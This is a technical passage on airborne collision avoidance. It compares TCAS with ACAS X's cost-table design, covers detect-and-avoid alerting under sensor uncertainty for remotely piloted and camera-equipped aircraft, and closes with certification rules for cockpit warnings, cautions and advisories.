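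But normal traffic often passes inside the thresholds. In the United States, an airliner flying on instruments and a light aircraft flying visually can legally pass 500 feet apart vertically, while the vertical threshold is never below 600 feet. *Characterization and Analysis of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Resolution Advisories* (Olszta and Olson, 2011) examined 36,689 RAs that radars recorded around five American cities and regions. About 66% came from encounters with 500 feet of separation. Another 7% came from encounters with 1,000 feet of separation in which at least one aircraft was levelling off. TCAS has no information about a pilot's intention to level off, so it projects the climb or descent as continuing towards the other aircraft's altitude.

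Most of these were probably nuisance alerts, and the designers had accepted some of them deliberately. They wanted pilots who passed 500 feet from other traffic to get a resolution advisory (RA) to hold their present vertical speed, in case they were about to change it. In roughly 80% of the 500-foot and 1,000-foot encounters, the RA required little or no change to the flight path. Counting nuisance alerts therefore overstates the disruption, and the designers of ACAS X later measured nuisance alerts and disruption separately.

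TCAS is also hard to change, because its many rules interact. The latest version, 7.1, contained only a few changes but took nearly six years to develop and validate. One change addressed a weakness in the earlier version, which could not reverse an RA when two aircraft climbed or descended together and stayed within 100 feet of each other vertically. This weakness contributed to the 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany, where one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend despite an RA to climb, and the other crew followed an RA to descend.

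### Turning the problem into states and costs

ACAS X replaces most of these rules with a table that engineers compute in advance. For each situation, the table lists the expected cost of every possible RA and of no alert, and the software on board selects the cheapest. To compute the table, engineers describe an encounter as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of repeated decisions with uncertain results. Katz and colleagues describe its four parts:

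- The state consists of the relative altitude $h$, the vertical speeds of the two aircraft, the RA already in force, and the time $\tau$ until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. Everything about the horizontal motion goes into $\tau$, which keeps the table small enough to compute. (A variant for uncrewed aircraft has a second table for turns.)
- The actions are the available RAs and "no alert".
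- The transition model gives the probability of each possible next state. It includes random accelerations by the other aircraft and a range of delays before the pilot responds.
- The costs are large for a collision and small for issuing, strengthening or reversing an RA.

In work on ACAS X, "collision" usually means a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. *ACAS X* (Rosenkrans, 2014) reports illustrative weights from an engineer on the project: a penalty of 1 for a near mid-air collision, a penalty of 0.01 for an alert, and a reward of 0.0001 for declaring the conflict over. With these weights and only one chance to alert, an RA would be worthwhile whenever it lowered the probability of a collision by more than one percentage point.

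In a real encounter the system can decide again every second, so the cost of an action has to include the best decisions that can follow it:

$$Q(s,a) = c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\min_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Here $c(s,a)$ is the immediate cost of action $a$ in state $s$, and the sum is the average cost of the possible next states $s'$, assuming the lowest-cost action in each. Engineers solve this backwards with dynamic programming, starting at $\tau = 0$, where each state either is a collision or isn't. They then calculate the costs one second earlier, and continue until the table covers the whole encounter.

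An invented example with one ten-second step shows why this differs from a fixed threshold. Two aircraft are flying level at nearly the same altitude, 30 seconds from a possible collision. An RA carries a penalty of 0.01 and a collision a penalty of 1. An RA now leaves a 0.1% chance of a collision, so its expected penalty is 0.01 + 0.001 = 0.011. If the system waits until 20 seconds remain, there is a 90% chance that the aircraft will have drifted far enough apart vertically to need no alert. In the other 10% of cases, an RA at that point leaves a 2% chance of a collision, for an expected penalty of 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.03. The expected penalty of waiting is therefore 0.1 × 0.03 = 0.003, which is lower than 0.011, so the table's entry is to wait.

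Waiting avoids nine alerts in ten but doubles the overall chance of a collision, from 0.1% to 0.2%. Whether that is acceptable depends on the weights. If the penalty for an alert were 0.001 instead of 0.01, the expected penalty would be 0.002 for an immediate RA and 0.0021 for waiting, so the table would select an immediate RA.

*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) shows the same effect in simplified tables. When the other aircraft is at nearly the same altitude, the best action is to delay the alert until it becomes clearer which aircraft will end up above. The delay surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years. It prevents both unnecessary alerts and RAs in the wrong direction, which the system would have to reverse. The simplified tables also have no alerts in the last five seconds, when a pilot who needs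 five seconds to respond can no longer avoid the collision. The real table assigns some probability to faster responses, so it can still recommend an alert that late.

The version of the table described in 2012 took about ten minutes to compute on a desktop computer and filled about 300 megabytes. A manufacturer can update the system by loading a new table without rewriting the software.

### Looking up an uncertain state

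The table assumes that the state is known, but the aircraft's sensors only estimate it. Transponder replies give accurate distances, poor bearings and altitudes rounded to fixed steps. The tracking software in ACAS X therefore outputs a belief, a set of possible states $s$ with weights $b(s)$ that add up to one. The system looks up the costs for each possible state and averages them:

$$Q(b,a) = \sum_{s} b(s)\,Q(s,a)$$

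Suppose another aircraft is 500 feet above yours. The tracker can't determine whether that aircraft is flying level, which would be harmless, or has started to descend. In this table, the first two columns of costs are invented, and the last two are their averages, weighted by two different estimates of the probability that the aircraft is descending.

| Action | Cost if it is level | Cost if it is descending | Average, 10% chance of descending | Average, 2% chance of descending |
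|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alert | 0 | 0.300 | 0.030 | **0.006** |
| Descend | 0.010 | 0.020 | **0.011** | 0.010 |
| Climb | 0.050 | 0.250 | 0.070 | 0.054 |

With a 10% chance that the other aircraft is descending, the best action is a resolution advisory to descend, even though that aircraft is probably level. With a 2% chance, the best action is no alert, and the switch comes at about 3.4%. A system that used only the most likely state would assume level flight in both cases and issue no alert.

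The 3.4% threshold follows from the four costs for "no alert" and "descend" rather than being set by hand. It would be different at another altitude or with less time left. Like the single-decision rule, it works only if the probabilities are calibrated.

The average also leaves out lasting uncertainty, because engineers compute the costs in the table as if the system will know the state exactly from the next second onwards.

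The software adds a few more penalties during flight for situations that would be awkward to include in the table. For example, these penalties prevent descend RAs close to the ground and RAs that would send two aircraft in the same direction.

### Nine rounds of tuning

Dynamic programming finds the best table for a given set of penalties, but people have to choose the penalties. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes how a team did this over nine iterations in fifteen months. In each iteration, the team computed a table, simulated it alongside TCAS, listed what was wrong and changed the penalties. They aimed to match or beat TCAS on every measure.

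Tests of ACAS X needed two sources of data, because near collisions are too rare to appear often in recordings. The safety tests used millions of encounters generated from a statistical model of how aircraft behave near one another, which earlier researchers had fitted to nine months of American radar data. The nuisance-alert tests replayed more than 100,000 recorded encounters from 21 busy areas around airports. Measures for these recorded encounters included the number of alerts, how far each resolution advisory (RA) departed from the aircraft's current vertical speed, and how often an RA reversed direction or told the pilot to cross the other aircraft's altitude. Pilots find reversals confusing and are reluctant to climb towards an aircraft above them.

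The first ACAS X table was much safer than TCAS in simulation, but pilots would not have accepted it. It produced nearly five times as many reversals as TCAS. In one encounter, the resolution advisory reversed ten times in 21 seconds, so the crew would have heard contradictory commands, and the aircraft still came too close. The table also produced 54% more altitude crossings than TCAS, many of which it then reversed.

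The team raised the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty for a second reversal in the same encounter infinite, which ruled it out. Through the first three iterations, ACAS X issued fewer alerts than TCAS, but more of them told pilots to climb or descend. To correct this, the team raised the general penalty for an alert and added one that grew with the difference between the advised vertical speed and the current one. Later tables replaced many of the climbs and descents with RAs to level off or hold the present vertical speed.

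These are the summary results for the last iteration:

| Measure | Change from TCAS |
|---|---|
| Risk of a near mid-air collision | −59% |
| Near collisions caused by the system itself | −50% |
| Near collisions it failed to prevent | −66% |
| All alerts | −59% |
| Alerts with 500 feet of separation | −67% |
| Alerts with 1,000 feet of separation | −71% |
| Alerts that require a manoeuvre | −28% |
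| Reversals | −65% |
| Altitude crossings | −53% |
| RAs later strengthened | +6% |

Disruptive alerts fell only about half as much as alerts overall, because many of the eliminated alerts had required no manoeuvre. The increase in strengthened RAs follows from the penalties used to optimise ACAS X. It starts with the gentlest RA that is likely to work and strengthens it if necessary, whereas TCAS often starts with a climb or descent and then weakens it. In the recorded encounters, TCAS weakened more than 9,200 climbs and descents to a level-off, compared with 14 for ACAS X.

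Many of the remaining alerts are unnecessary. Holland and colleagues report that more than 80% of TCAS alerts occur during normal operations. ACAS X leaves 41 of every 100 TCAS alerts. Even if all the alerts it removed were from normal operations, at least 21 of the remaining 41, or about half, would be too.

Radars had recorded these encounters because TCAS gave an alert, which also made them a favourable test for ACAS X. Replaying them shows which of those alerts ACAS X would omit, but not where it might give an alert when TCAS doesn't.

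Another type of nuisance alert occurred because the model behind the table did not include approaches to closely spaced parallel runways, so aircraft following their own approach paths looked dangerous. At an earlier stage of the work, Kochenderfer and colleagues found that ACAS X gave over a third more alerts than TCAS during these approaches. The engineers added a separate mode, ACAS Xo, to solve this. Because the sensors can't supply the extra information about the situation, the pilot selects the aircraft on the neighbouring approach, and the system applies different logic to it.

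### European tests of ACAS Xa

EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) compared a later version of ACAS Xa with TCAS, using simulated encounters equivalent to about thirty billion flight hours of European traffic. It also used recorded encounters in which one or both systems gave an RA in simulation, which avoids the bias towards encounters where TCAS had alerted. ACAS Xa still gave about 60% fewer RAs, so the choice of recordings does not fully explain the earlier result.

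The safety improvement was smaller than in the American study. The safety benefit was 16% to 24% greater than with TCAS when all pilots followed their RAs, and about 47% greater when one pilot did not. The traffic, software version and mix of equipment all differed from those in the 2013 study, so the 59% reduction in risk found there should not be assumed to apply under other conditions. The larger gain with an unresponsive pilot would be expected because the table allows for uncertain responses, and it matters for accidents like the one over Überlingen.

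EUROCONTROL also found several ways in which ACAS Xa did worse:

- Only 85% of very close encounters triggered an RA, compared with 97% for TCAS. In all the encounters without one, the aircraft were converging very slowly.
- Between 5,000 and 13,500 feet, TCAS was slightly more effective when both aircraft had a collision avoidance system.
- More RAs led to altitude changes of over 300 feet.
- In 104 encounters with an aircraft that had no collision avoidance system, the traffic advisory came less than five seconds before the RA or not at all. TCAS had 71 such cases.

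The simulations showed no harm to safety from the missing RAs, which EUROCONTROL considers closely tied to the lower alert rate. They could still affect trust, because a pilot who sees another aircraft pass very close and hears no RA may conclude that the system has failed. EUROCONTROL recommends that training material tell pilots that some very close encounters won't produce an RA, and that an RA may come without a timely traffic advisory. It judged ACAS Xa acceptable for European operations and asked for the system to be monitored in service.

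According to Katz and colleagues, engineers flew 279 scripted encounters during development and found several performance problems that had not appeared in simulation. A nine-month evaluation on flights across the United States then led to changes in the traffic advisories and tracking software.

### Standards and use

RTCA and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for avionics in the US and Europe, published the first standard for ACAS Xa in 2018 and a revision in June 2023. ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* added the system to the international rules from 3 November 2022. European law has allowed it as an alternative to TCAS version 7.1 since 10 March 2025.

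Maggard (2023) reported in *Collision Avoidance Systems*, a presentation for the FAA, that no one had applied for approval of ACAS Xa equipment under the American standard, in effect since February 2020. The FAA had stopped accepting applications for new TCAS designs in March 2022. In April 2025, EUROCONTROL wrote that it was unclear when the first aircraft with ACAS Xa would fly in Europe, because some components still needed approval and the supply of equipment was uncertain. At least 25,000 aircraft worldwide had TCAS.

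The International Federation of Airworthiness says in a 2026 commentary that ACAS Xa is already in use and replaces TCAS when airlines renew their avionics. Regulators' accounts do not go that far, and it is unclear how many aircraft carry the system in late 2026. ACAS Xa has well-established standards and legal approval, but it lacks a published record of alerts from years of airline service comparable to the one for TCAS.

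The FAA's rules for ACAS Xa also treat the two kinds of error differently. Maggard lists a missing or incorrect RA as a "hazardous" failure and a false RA as "major", one level lower. A false RA is still serious because it can send an aircraft off its assigned altitude and towards other traffic.

### What carries over to learned models

Engineers calculated the ACAS X table from explicit models of aircraft and pilots, and from explicit penalties for unwanted events. They did not train it on images or examples of good alerts, although MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2025), which helped to develop ACAS X, calls the system "AI-informed". If the table produces a bad result, as with the repeated reversals, engineers can find the responsible penalty and change it.

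A runway camera could use the same kind of calculation. The state might consist of the position error, the height above the runway and whether an alert is already on. The actions might be no alert, a message to check another instrument, and an instruction to break off the approach. A penalty for switching the alert on and off would limit repeated switching, as hysteresis does. With the resulting table, the system could wait for more images at ten miles and alert at once near the ground, without a separate filter for each phase. Designers could tune the table as Holland and colleagues did, using one set of data for dangerous errors and another for everyday approaches, and examine individual alert sequences as well as averages.

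An accurate belief is harder to produce from a camera than from a transponder. Engineers have an explicit model of the transponder's measurement errors, but a camera system would have to rely on the network's own uncertainty estimates. In the example of the aircraft 500 feet above, the difference between 2% and 10% decided whether the pilot got an alert, and a network could easily be wrong by that much in fog. Better costs can't correct this error, because the lookup can't detect that the belief's weights are wrong.

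The models would also have to include how long errors persist from image to image, which engineers have measured on only a few approaches. No one has a dataset of camera errors comparable to the nine months of radar data used to build the encounter model.

Other aircraft broadcast their satellite-derived positions, which are usually more precise than the transponder measurements. ACAS Xa doesn't use a broadcast position for an RA until it has checked that position by interrogating the transponder, and it goes back to the transponder measurements if the check fails. This safeguard would suit a camera better than ACAS Xa's probabilities do. A landing system could require the camera's position to agree with another source before using it.

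Learned components could also enter ACAS X. Its design accepts data from cameras and infrared sensors, which can detect aircraft without transponders, but Katz and colleagues note that such sensors can be difficult to model. Researchers have also trained neural networks to reproduce the table in less memory. Because those networks take only a few numbers as input, verification software can check a whole range of situations, for example whether the network always advises a climb when both aircraft are level and the other one is below. A network that takes images has no equivalent range to check, because a 224 by 224 image has about 50,000 pixel positions and no one can write down which combinations of values show a foggy runway.

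## Traffic alerts for remote pilots from uncertain tracks

Remote pilots cannot look out of a window for the other aircraft, as pilots on board usually can when ACAS Xa alerts them. US flight rules require pilots to see and avoid other aircraft and stay "well clear" of them, which pilots on board judge by eye. Remote pilots rely instead on detect-and-avoid (DAA) equipment, which finds other traffic, predicts conflicts and raises alerts. They need alerts earlier than pilots on board do, because they have to enter each manoeuvre at a control station and send it over a data link.

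The equipment works from tracks, which are running estimates of each aircraft's position and velocity. Errors in a track can make an alert late or unnecessary, or make it flicker on and off.

### Well clear in feet and seconds

Software can't use a pilot's judgement of distance, so RTCA's standard for DAA systems, DO-365, defines well clear with numbers. Narkawicz, Muñoz and Dutle, in *Sensor Uncertainty Mitigation and Dynamic Well Clear Volumes in DAIDALUS*, give the formulas. Two aircraft lose well clear when they are within 450 feet of each other vertically and meet either of these horizontal conditions:

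- They are within 4,000 feet of each other.
- They are on course to pass within 4,000 feet, and a quantity called modified tau is 35 seconds or less.

For two aircraft at distance $r$, closing at speed $c$, modified tau is

$$\tau_{\text{mod}} = \frac{r^2 - D^2}{r\,c}, \qquad D = 4{,}000 \text{ feet}$$

This is the time to a collision, $r/c$, shortened so that it reaches zero when the aircraft are 4,000 feet apart. Two aircraft closing head-on at 300 feet a second (178 knots) lose well clear when they are about 11,850 feet apart, or nearly two nautical miles.

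Other definitions are simpler. For traffic without a working transponder, which only radar or a camera can detect, Wu and Lee (2019) list 2,200 feet horizontally, 450 feet vertically and no time condition. PX4, an autopilot program for small drones, has a mode that uses 2,000 feet and 250 feet. *Uncertainty Quantification on State-Based Conflict Detection and Resolution Algorithms* (2025) points out that navigation errors matter more for drones because their separation distances are much smaller.

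DO-365 has three main alerts. The times and spoken messages below come from *An Exploratory Evaluation of UAS Detect and Avoid Operations* (Rorie, Monk and colleagues), and the expected responses come from *Evaluating the Preventive Alert Function for UAS Detect and Avoid Systems* (Williams, Mofle and Choi, 2021).

| Alert | Prediction | Time ahead | Spoken message | Expected response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
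| Preventive | The aircraft will pass 450 to 700 feet apart vertically | 55 seconds | "Traffic, monitor" | Hold altitude and watch for a change in the other aircraft's altitude |
| Corrective | Loss of well clear | 55 seconds | "Traffic, avoid" | Choose a manoeuvre and, if time permits, ask the controller to approve it |
| Warning | Loss of well clear | 25 seconds | "Traffic, maneuver now", twice | Manoeuvre at once, then tell the controller |

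The standard classifies the preventive and corrective alerts as cautions. In the head-on example, the corrective alert would come at about 4.7 nautical miles and the warning at about 3.2.

### From tracks to alerts and bands

NASA's open-source DAIDALUS (Detect and Avoid Alerting Logic for Unmanned Systems) is the standard's reference software. It turns tracks into alerts as follows:

1. Other software combines the sensor data into tracks. According to the manual from NASA, DAIDALUS itself doesn't filter or merge them.
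2. DAIDALUS extends both aircraft's tracks in straight lines at constant speed.
3. For each alert level, it calculates whether and when the aircraft would enter that level's protected volume. It outputs the most severe level whose time limit they meet.
4. It repeats the prediction for other headings, speeds and altitudes that the remote aircraft could fly. The display shows the ranges that would lead to a loss of well clear as coloured bands, and the pilot chooses a manoeuvre outside them.
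5. If every available manoeuvre leads to a loss of well clear, it calculates recovery bands, which show how to restore the separation.

An aircraft near the edge of a protected volume can produce an alert on one update and none on the next. *Applying Sensor Uncertainty Mitigation Schemes to Detect-and-Avoid Systems* (Abramson, Refai and colleagues, 2020) describes two remedies in DO-365. An alert must stay on for at least four seconds unless a more severe one replaces it. The standard also suggests an M-of-N filter, which starts an alert only when at least M of the last N updates call for one. NASA's simulations used 2 of 4, which delays a steady alert by one second at one update a second. A larger M would remove more unnecessary alerts but add delay, and when another aircraft suddenly turns towards the remote aircraft, the standard allows at most five seconds between that aircraft entering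 the hazard zone and the alert.

Abramson and colleagues add that neither remedy removes slow drifts in the track, for the same reason that voting across frames fails on persistent errors. The filters also leave the bands unsteady, so a heading that looked safe when the pilot chose it may be inside a band a few seconds later.

### A margin that grows with the errors

DAIDALUS can also use a track's stated uncertainty directly. Its sensor uncertainty mitigation takes the standard deviations of position and velocity, multiplies each by a chosen number, and treats the results as the largest possible errors. It then predicts a loss of well clear if any position and velocity within those bounds would lead to one. With the simpler 2,200-foot definition, this is equivalent to enlarging the protected radius. For a prediction $t$ seconds ahead, the radius becomes

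$$R(t) = 2{,}200 + z_p\,\sigma_p + z_v\,\sigma_v\,t$$

Here $\sigma_p$ and $\sigma_v$ are the standard deviations of the relative position and velocity, in the horizontal direction where each is largest, and $z_p$ and $z_v$ are the multipliers. The velocity error is multiplied by time, so an error of 20 feet a second adds 1,100 feet over 55 seconds. DAIDALUS uses a smaller velocity multiplier at longer range to keep distant traffic from setting off too many alerts.

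The table compares three tracks with $z_p = 2$ and $z_v = 1$. Their reported positions and velocities are assumed to be exactly right, to isolate the effect of the margin.

| | No margin | Precise track | Noisy track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of position | – | 50 feet | 300 feet |
| Standard deviation of velocity | – | 5 feet per second | 20 feet per second |
| Protected radius 25 seconds ahead | 2,200 feet | 2,425 feet | 3,300 feet |
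| Distance at the warning, closing head-on at 300 feet per second | 9,700 feet | 9,925 feet | 10,800 feet |
| How much earlier the warning comes | – | 0.8 seconds | 3.7 seconds |
| Unnecessary warnings for every 100 necessary ones | 0 | 10 | 50 |

The last row assumes that traffic is equally likely to pass at any distance to the side. With the noisy track, aircraft that would pass between 2,200 and 3,300 feet away also set off warnings, half as many as aircraft that would pass within 2,200 feet. The positive predictive value falls from 91% with the precise track to 67%. In return, the pilot gets nearly four more seconds and some protection if the other aircraft is closer than it appears.

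Narkawicz and colleagues used a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify the method. If both aircraft fly straight and the true errors stay within the bounds, the algorithm will detect every loss of well clear. The proof doesn't cover how often the errors stay within the bounds, which depends on whether the sensor's standard deviations are accurate.

### Simulations with radar noise

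In *Impact of Airborne Radar Uncertainties on Detect-and-Avoid Systems' Performance*, Wu and Lee (2020) simulated more than 72,000 encounters between slow remotely piloted aircraft and traffic without transponders. With perfect tracks, a simulated pilot who followed the guidance had 7.3% as many losses of well clear as one who did nothing. Noise typical of a real airborne radar doubled that figure when DAIDALUS used a fixed margin, but the uncertainty-based margin kept it below 10%. With the largest errors the radar standard permits, the figure under the uncertainty-based margin was 11.2%.

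The improvement came with alerts in more encounters and over 20% more manoeuvres. Near mid-air collisions were too rare in the simulations to compare reliably.

Abramson and colleagues tested whether live uncertainty estimates work better than a well-chosen fixed margin. They simulated over 80,000 encounters and measured how deeply aircraft intruded into each other's protected volume, as a percentage of the intrusion with no pilot response. With radar noise and no margin, the result was 16.2%, more than twice the figure for perfect tracks. A fixed horizontal margin of about 1,100 feet reduced it to 8.0%, and adding a vertical margin reduced it to 6.5%. The best uncertainty-based settings did about as well as the two fixed margins combined, but the most cautious of them more than doubled the pilot's workload. Multipliers of 3 or more on the horizontal uncertainty also blocked every heading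 too early, which switched the display to recovery guidance more than 20 seconds before the loss of well clear. The best compromise was a multiplier of 2, which was only slightly better overall than the fixed margins.

That small advantage makes sense for a radar whose noise varies little, because a fixed margin that is right on average is then nearly right in every case. Live estimates should be more useful for a sensor whose errors vary widely, such as a camera in changing light, provided the estimates are accurate.

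Theunissen (2024), in *Sensor Uncertainty Mitigation for Detect and Avoid Systems*, used the standard's test encounters. Of these, 302 require an alert and 84 must not produce one. The table compares tracks from ADS-B, in which aircraft broadcast their satellite-derived positions, with tracks from Mode C transponder replies, which give poor bearings. The narrow threshold is the smallest the standard allows, and the wide one is the outer limit for warnings.

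| Tracks and method | Late or missed alerts | Early alerts | Unnecessary alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADS-B, narrow threshold | 11.9% | 0% | 4.8% |
| ADS-B, wide threshold | 3.6% | 19.2% | 4.8% |
| ADS-B, uncertainty mitigation | 0.7% | 0.7% | 4.8% |
| Mode C, narrow threshold | 10.6% | 7.9% | 27.3% |
| Mode C, wide threshold | 5.3% | 23.5% | 35.7% |
| Mode C, uncertainty mitigation | 4.0% | 3.6% | 28.6% |

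Moving the threshold mostly traded late alerts for early ones. Theunissen's mitigation reduced late alerts without adding early ones because, besides enlarging the protected volume, it adjusted the M-of-N filter and alert times for each type of sensor and filtered less when little time remained. However, Theunissen tuned it on the same encounters used to test it, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones. With Mode C, more than a quarter of the encounters that needed no alert still produced one, and better processing can't remove all of these alerts while the bearing measurements remain so poor.

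### How remote pilots respond

The pilot model in Wu and Lee's simulations, based on experiments with real pilots, allows 5 seconds to notice an alert and plan a manoeuvre, 11 seconds to get the controller's approval, and 3 seconds to enter and transmit the command. A response to a corrective alert therefore takes 19 seconds. A warning needs no prior approval, so the response takes 8 seconds and leaves 17 of the 25 seconds for the manoeuvre. According to Abramson and colleagues, a manoeuvre usually needs 10 to 20 seconds, so if noise delays the alert by several seconds, it may come too late.

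Monk, Fern and colleagues (2018), in *Utility of Visual and Auditory Warning Alerting for Traffic Avoidance*, studied how the warning alert affects these times. Fifteen pilots flew a simulated MQ-9 Reaper, a large remotely piloted aircraft. One group had only caution-level alerts, another also heard the spoken warning, and a third had both the spoken warning and a red symbol. In encounters that began 25 seconds or less before a loss of well clear, the results were:

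| Alerts | Average time to send a manoeuvre | Contacted the controller first | Lost well clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautions only | 12.6 seconds | 76% | 47.1% |
| Spoken warning added | 8.9 seconds | 42% | 40.8% |
| Spoken warning and red symbol added | 8.1 seconds | 12% | 15.5% |

When pilots received only cautions, most losses happened because they spent the remaining time talking to the controller. The warning indicated that they no longer had time to do so. Much of the high loss rate with the spoken warning alone came from two pilots who chose poor manoeuvres, so the table overstates the benefit of the symbol.

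The same alerts worked badly near an airport, where aircraft normally fly closer together than DO-365's original definition of well clear permits. Rorie and colleagues had 18 pilots fly simulated approaches with planned conflicts and other airport traffic. About 60% of the aircraft that met the criteria for an alert were not part of a planned conflict. Pilots with the full set of alerts took 18.4 seconds on average to send a manoeuvre after a warning, compared with 10.0 seconds in earlier studies away from airports. Across all the displays tested, 37% of the aircraft that met the criteria for a corrective or warning alert later lost well clear, compared with 3% in the earlier studies.

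Pilot hesitation caused 34% of those losses. Rorie and colleagues conclude that frequent alerts made it harder for pilots to tell dangerous traffic from safely separated traffic. Another 33% happened because an aircraft turned or changed speed so late that the first alert came less than 15 seconds before the loss. This study didn't isolate the effect of sensor noise, but a margin enlarged for noisy tracks would add alerts of the kind that made these pilots hesitate.

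Pilots may also manoeuvre when an alert does not require it. In Williams and colleagues' simulation, 5 of 32 pilots manoeuvred in response to a preventive alert, which means they should only monitor the traffic.

### How ACAS Xu uses the same uncertainty

ACAS Xu, the ACAS X variant for uncrewed aircraft, can advise turns as well as climbs and descents. According to *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026), the inputs to its horizontal table are the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its relative heading, both speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The outputs are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn left or right.

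Like ACAS Xa, it represents an uncertain track as a set of weighted possibilities and averages their costs. DAIDALUS acts on the worst possibility within its error bounds, however improbable, and ignores everything outside them. TCAS uses a single best estimate, and Katz and colleagues note that it withholds a resolution advisory when the other aircraft's track is highly uncertain.

Averaging and worst-case margins can respond to noise in opposite ways. Suppose the tracks of two aircraft at the same altitude predict a direct hit, and the error in the predicted miss distance is Gaussian. The probability that they pass within 500 feet is 95% if the standard deviation is 250 feet, but 20% if it is 2,000 feet. If the tracks instead predict a miss of 1,500 feet, the same increase in noise raises the probability from almost zero to 15%. DAIDALUS, which uses worst-case margins, alerts earlier in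 both cases when the track is noisier. ACAS Xu, which averages, would have less reason to alert at once to the real danger and more reason to alert to the harmless pass, because the two probabilities are now close. Waiting for better data may be right if time remains, but that depends on the track improving.

Noise also complicates testing. Theunissen reports that DO-365B, a later revision of the standard, exempts ACAS Xu from some test encounters that it fails. One reason is that the aircraft pass so close to an alert boundary that noise determines the result.

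### Cameras that detect other aircraft

Small drones often can't carry a radar, but a camera with a learned detector is much lighter. Kapoor, Higgins and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstrating ViSafe*, built such a system and flight-tested it for about 80 hours, with closing speeds of up to 144 km/h. One network finds possible aircraft in pairs of successive images and estimates their distance. A second network rejects those that don't look like aircraft. The system processes images from two cameras eight times a second. It steers the drone away by itself, so the tests provide evidence for automatic avoidance but don't show how a remote pilot would cope with its alerts.

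Avoidance is active only while the detector has a track, so a missed aircraft produces neither an alert nor a manoeuvre. Misses tend to come in runs. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026), a study of drones that chase other drones, simulates these runs with a detector that switches between a "detecting" state and a "blind" one. If such a detector misses 10% of frames at eight frames a second and has a 10% chance of leaving the blind state at each frame, its blind spells last 1.25 seconds on average and start about every 12.5 seconds. Nearly half last at least a second, whereas spells that long would almost never occur if the misses were independent.

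A phantom track is the opposite error. A bird or a mark on the lens can appear in every frame and form a smooth track that passes any M-of-N filter. The detector may give this track a confidence score of 0.6, but DAIDALUS accepts only positions, velocities and their standard deviations, so it has no input for the probability that a track is real. Converting a low confidence score into a large standard deviation would widen the margin, and the most doubtful objects would set off the earliest alerts. The designer has to decide separately whether a track is credible enough to pass to DAIDALUS.

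Distance is the hardest quantity for a single camera to estimate. If the other aircraft's wingspan $W$ is known, its distance is

$$r = \frac{f\,W}{w}$$

where $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels and $w$ is the apparent wingspan in pixels. Take a focal length of 2,000 pixels and a 10-metre wingspan, which would span 10 pixels at 2,000 metres. A measurement of 12 pixels gives 1,667 metres and one of 8 pixels gives 2,500 metres, so equal pixel errors produce unequal distance errors. If the wingspan is really 10 metres but the software assumes 15, every distance comes out 50% too long for the whole encounter, and the alert comes late. A network that estimates distance directly can make a similar mistake, because a small aircraft nearby can look like a large one further away.

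These errors violate the assumptions of the Kalman filter, the usual tracking method. The filter predicts each new position and averages it with the measurement, giving more weight to whichever has the smaller stated variance. The standard form assumes that errors average zero and are independent from frame to frame, and its stated variances describe the full range of possible errors only if those errors are Gaussian. Kapoor and colleagues found that distance estimates were noisier than angle estimates and that a single filter let the distance errors degrade the angles, so they used a separate filter for each. This protects the angle estimates but doesn't correct a persistent distance error.

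As with averaged runway positions, the tracker will underestimate its uncertainty if it treats lasting errors as independent. DAIDALUS would then reduce its margin as the track appeared to improve, even though the distance error remained.

Delay adds another error that the network's uncertainty estimate doesn't include. In the interception study, the simulated drone combines each late detection with its current orientation, so any rotation during the delay looks like movement of the other aircraft. With a delay of 0.2 seconds and a turn of 7 degrees a second, the bearing is off by 1.4 degrees, over three times the typical radar error in Wu and Lee's simulations. The error appears just as the drone turns to avoid traffic. Recording the time of each image and using the drone's orientation at that moment would remove most of the error.

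DAIDALUS has an alternative method that doesn't assume Gaussian errors. It uses Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often any random quantity can exceed its mean by a given number of standard deviations. Keeping that chance at or below 5% requires a margin of 4.4 standard deviations, compared with 1.6 for Gaussian errors. The method still needs the correct mean and standard deviation. To get these for a camera network, engineers would have to compare its tracks with the true positions of other aircraft, covering the aircraft sizes and flight conditions it would encounter, and measure how long its errors last.

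## Giving a model's alert a place among warnings, cautions and advisories

Once a flag has passed its threshold and filter, the designer has to decide what kind of alert it becomes, if any. In large aeroplanes, certification rules set the choices. A message about the runway camera also competes for the crew's attention with fire bells, terrain warnings and routine messages from other equipment.

### The alerting rules

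FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022) contains the American rule, which took effect in January 2011. The European rule, CS 25.1322, is nearly identical and appears in EASA's *CS 25.1321 Arrangement and visibility*. Both add colours and attention-getting cues to the three levels of urgency:

| Level | Crew must notice | Crew must respond | Colour | Attention-getting cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
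| Warning | Immediately | Immediately | Red | At least two senses |
| Caution | Immediately | Later | Amber or yellow | At least two senses |
| Advisory | During normal scanning | Possibly, later | Any except red or green | Usually visual only |

The FAA's guidance treats some warnings as time-critical, including terrain and windshear warnings and a collision avoidance system's resolution advisories. Each needs its own voice message or tone and its own indication in front of each pilot, so that neither pilot has to look elsewhere to find out what is wrong. Status messages are not alerts and need no response from the crew, though some help determine whether the aircraft can leave on its next flight.

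Every alert must disappear when the condition that triggered it ends. Designers must minimise the effects of false and nuisance alerts. If a faulty alerting function keeps distracting the crew, they need a way to silence it that they can't operate by accident or habit. The cockpit must show clearly when they have silenced it. The FAA doesn't accept pulling a circuit breaker as the main way to silence a false alert.

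Another rule, 25.1309, in the version in FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), requires that the crew get information about unsafe conditions in the aircraft's systems in time to take corrective action. The previous version required "warning information", so the new wording leaves the form of the message more open. Low confidence in the runway camera can be an unsafe condition if the autopilot is using the camera to steer towards the runway, but probably isn't if the crew is following a radio beam and the camera only provides a comparison.

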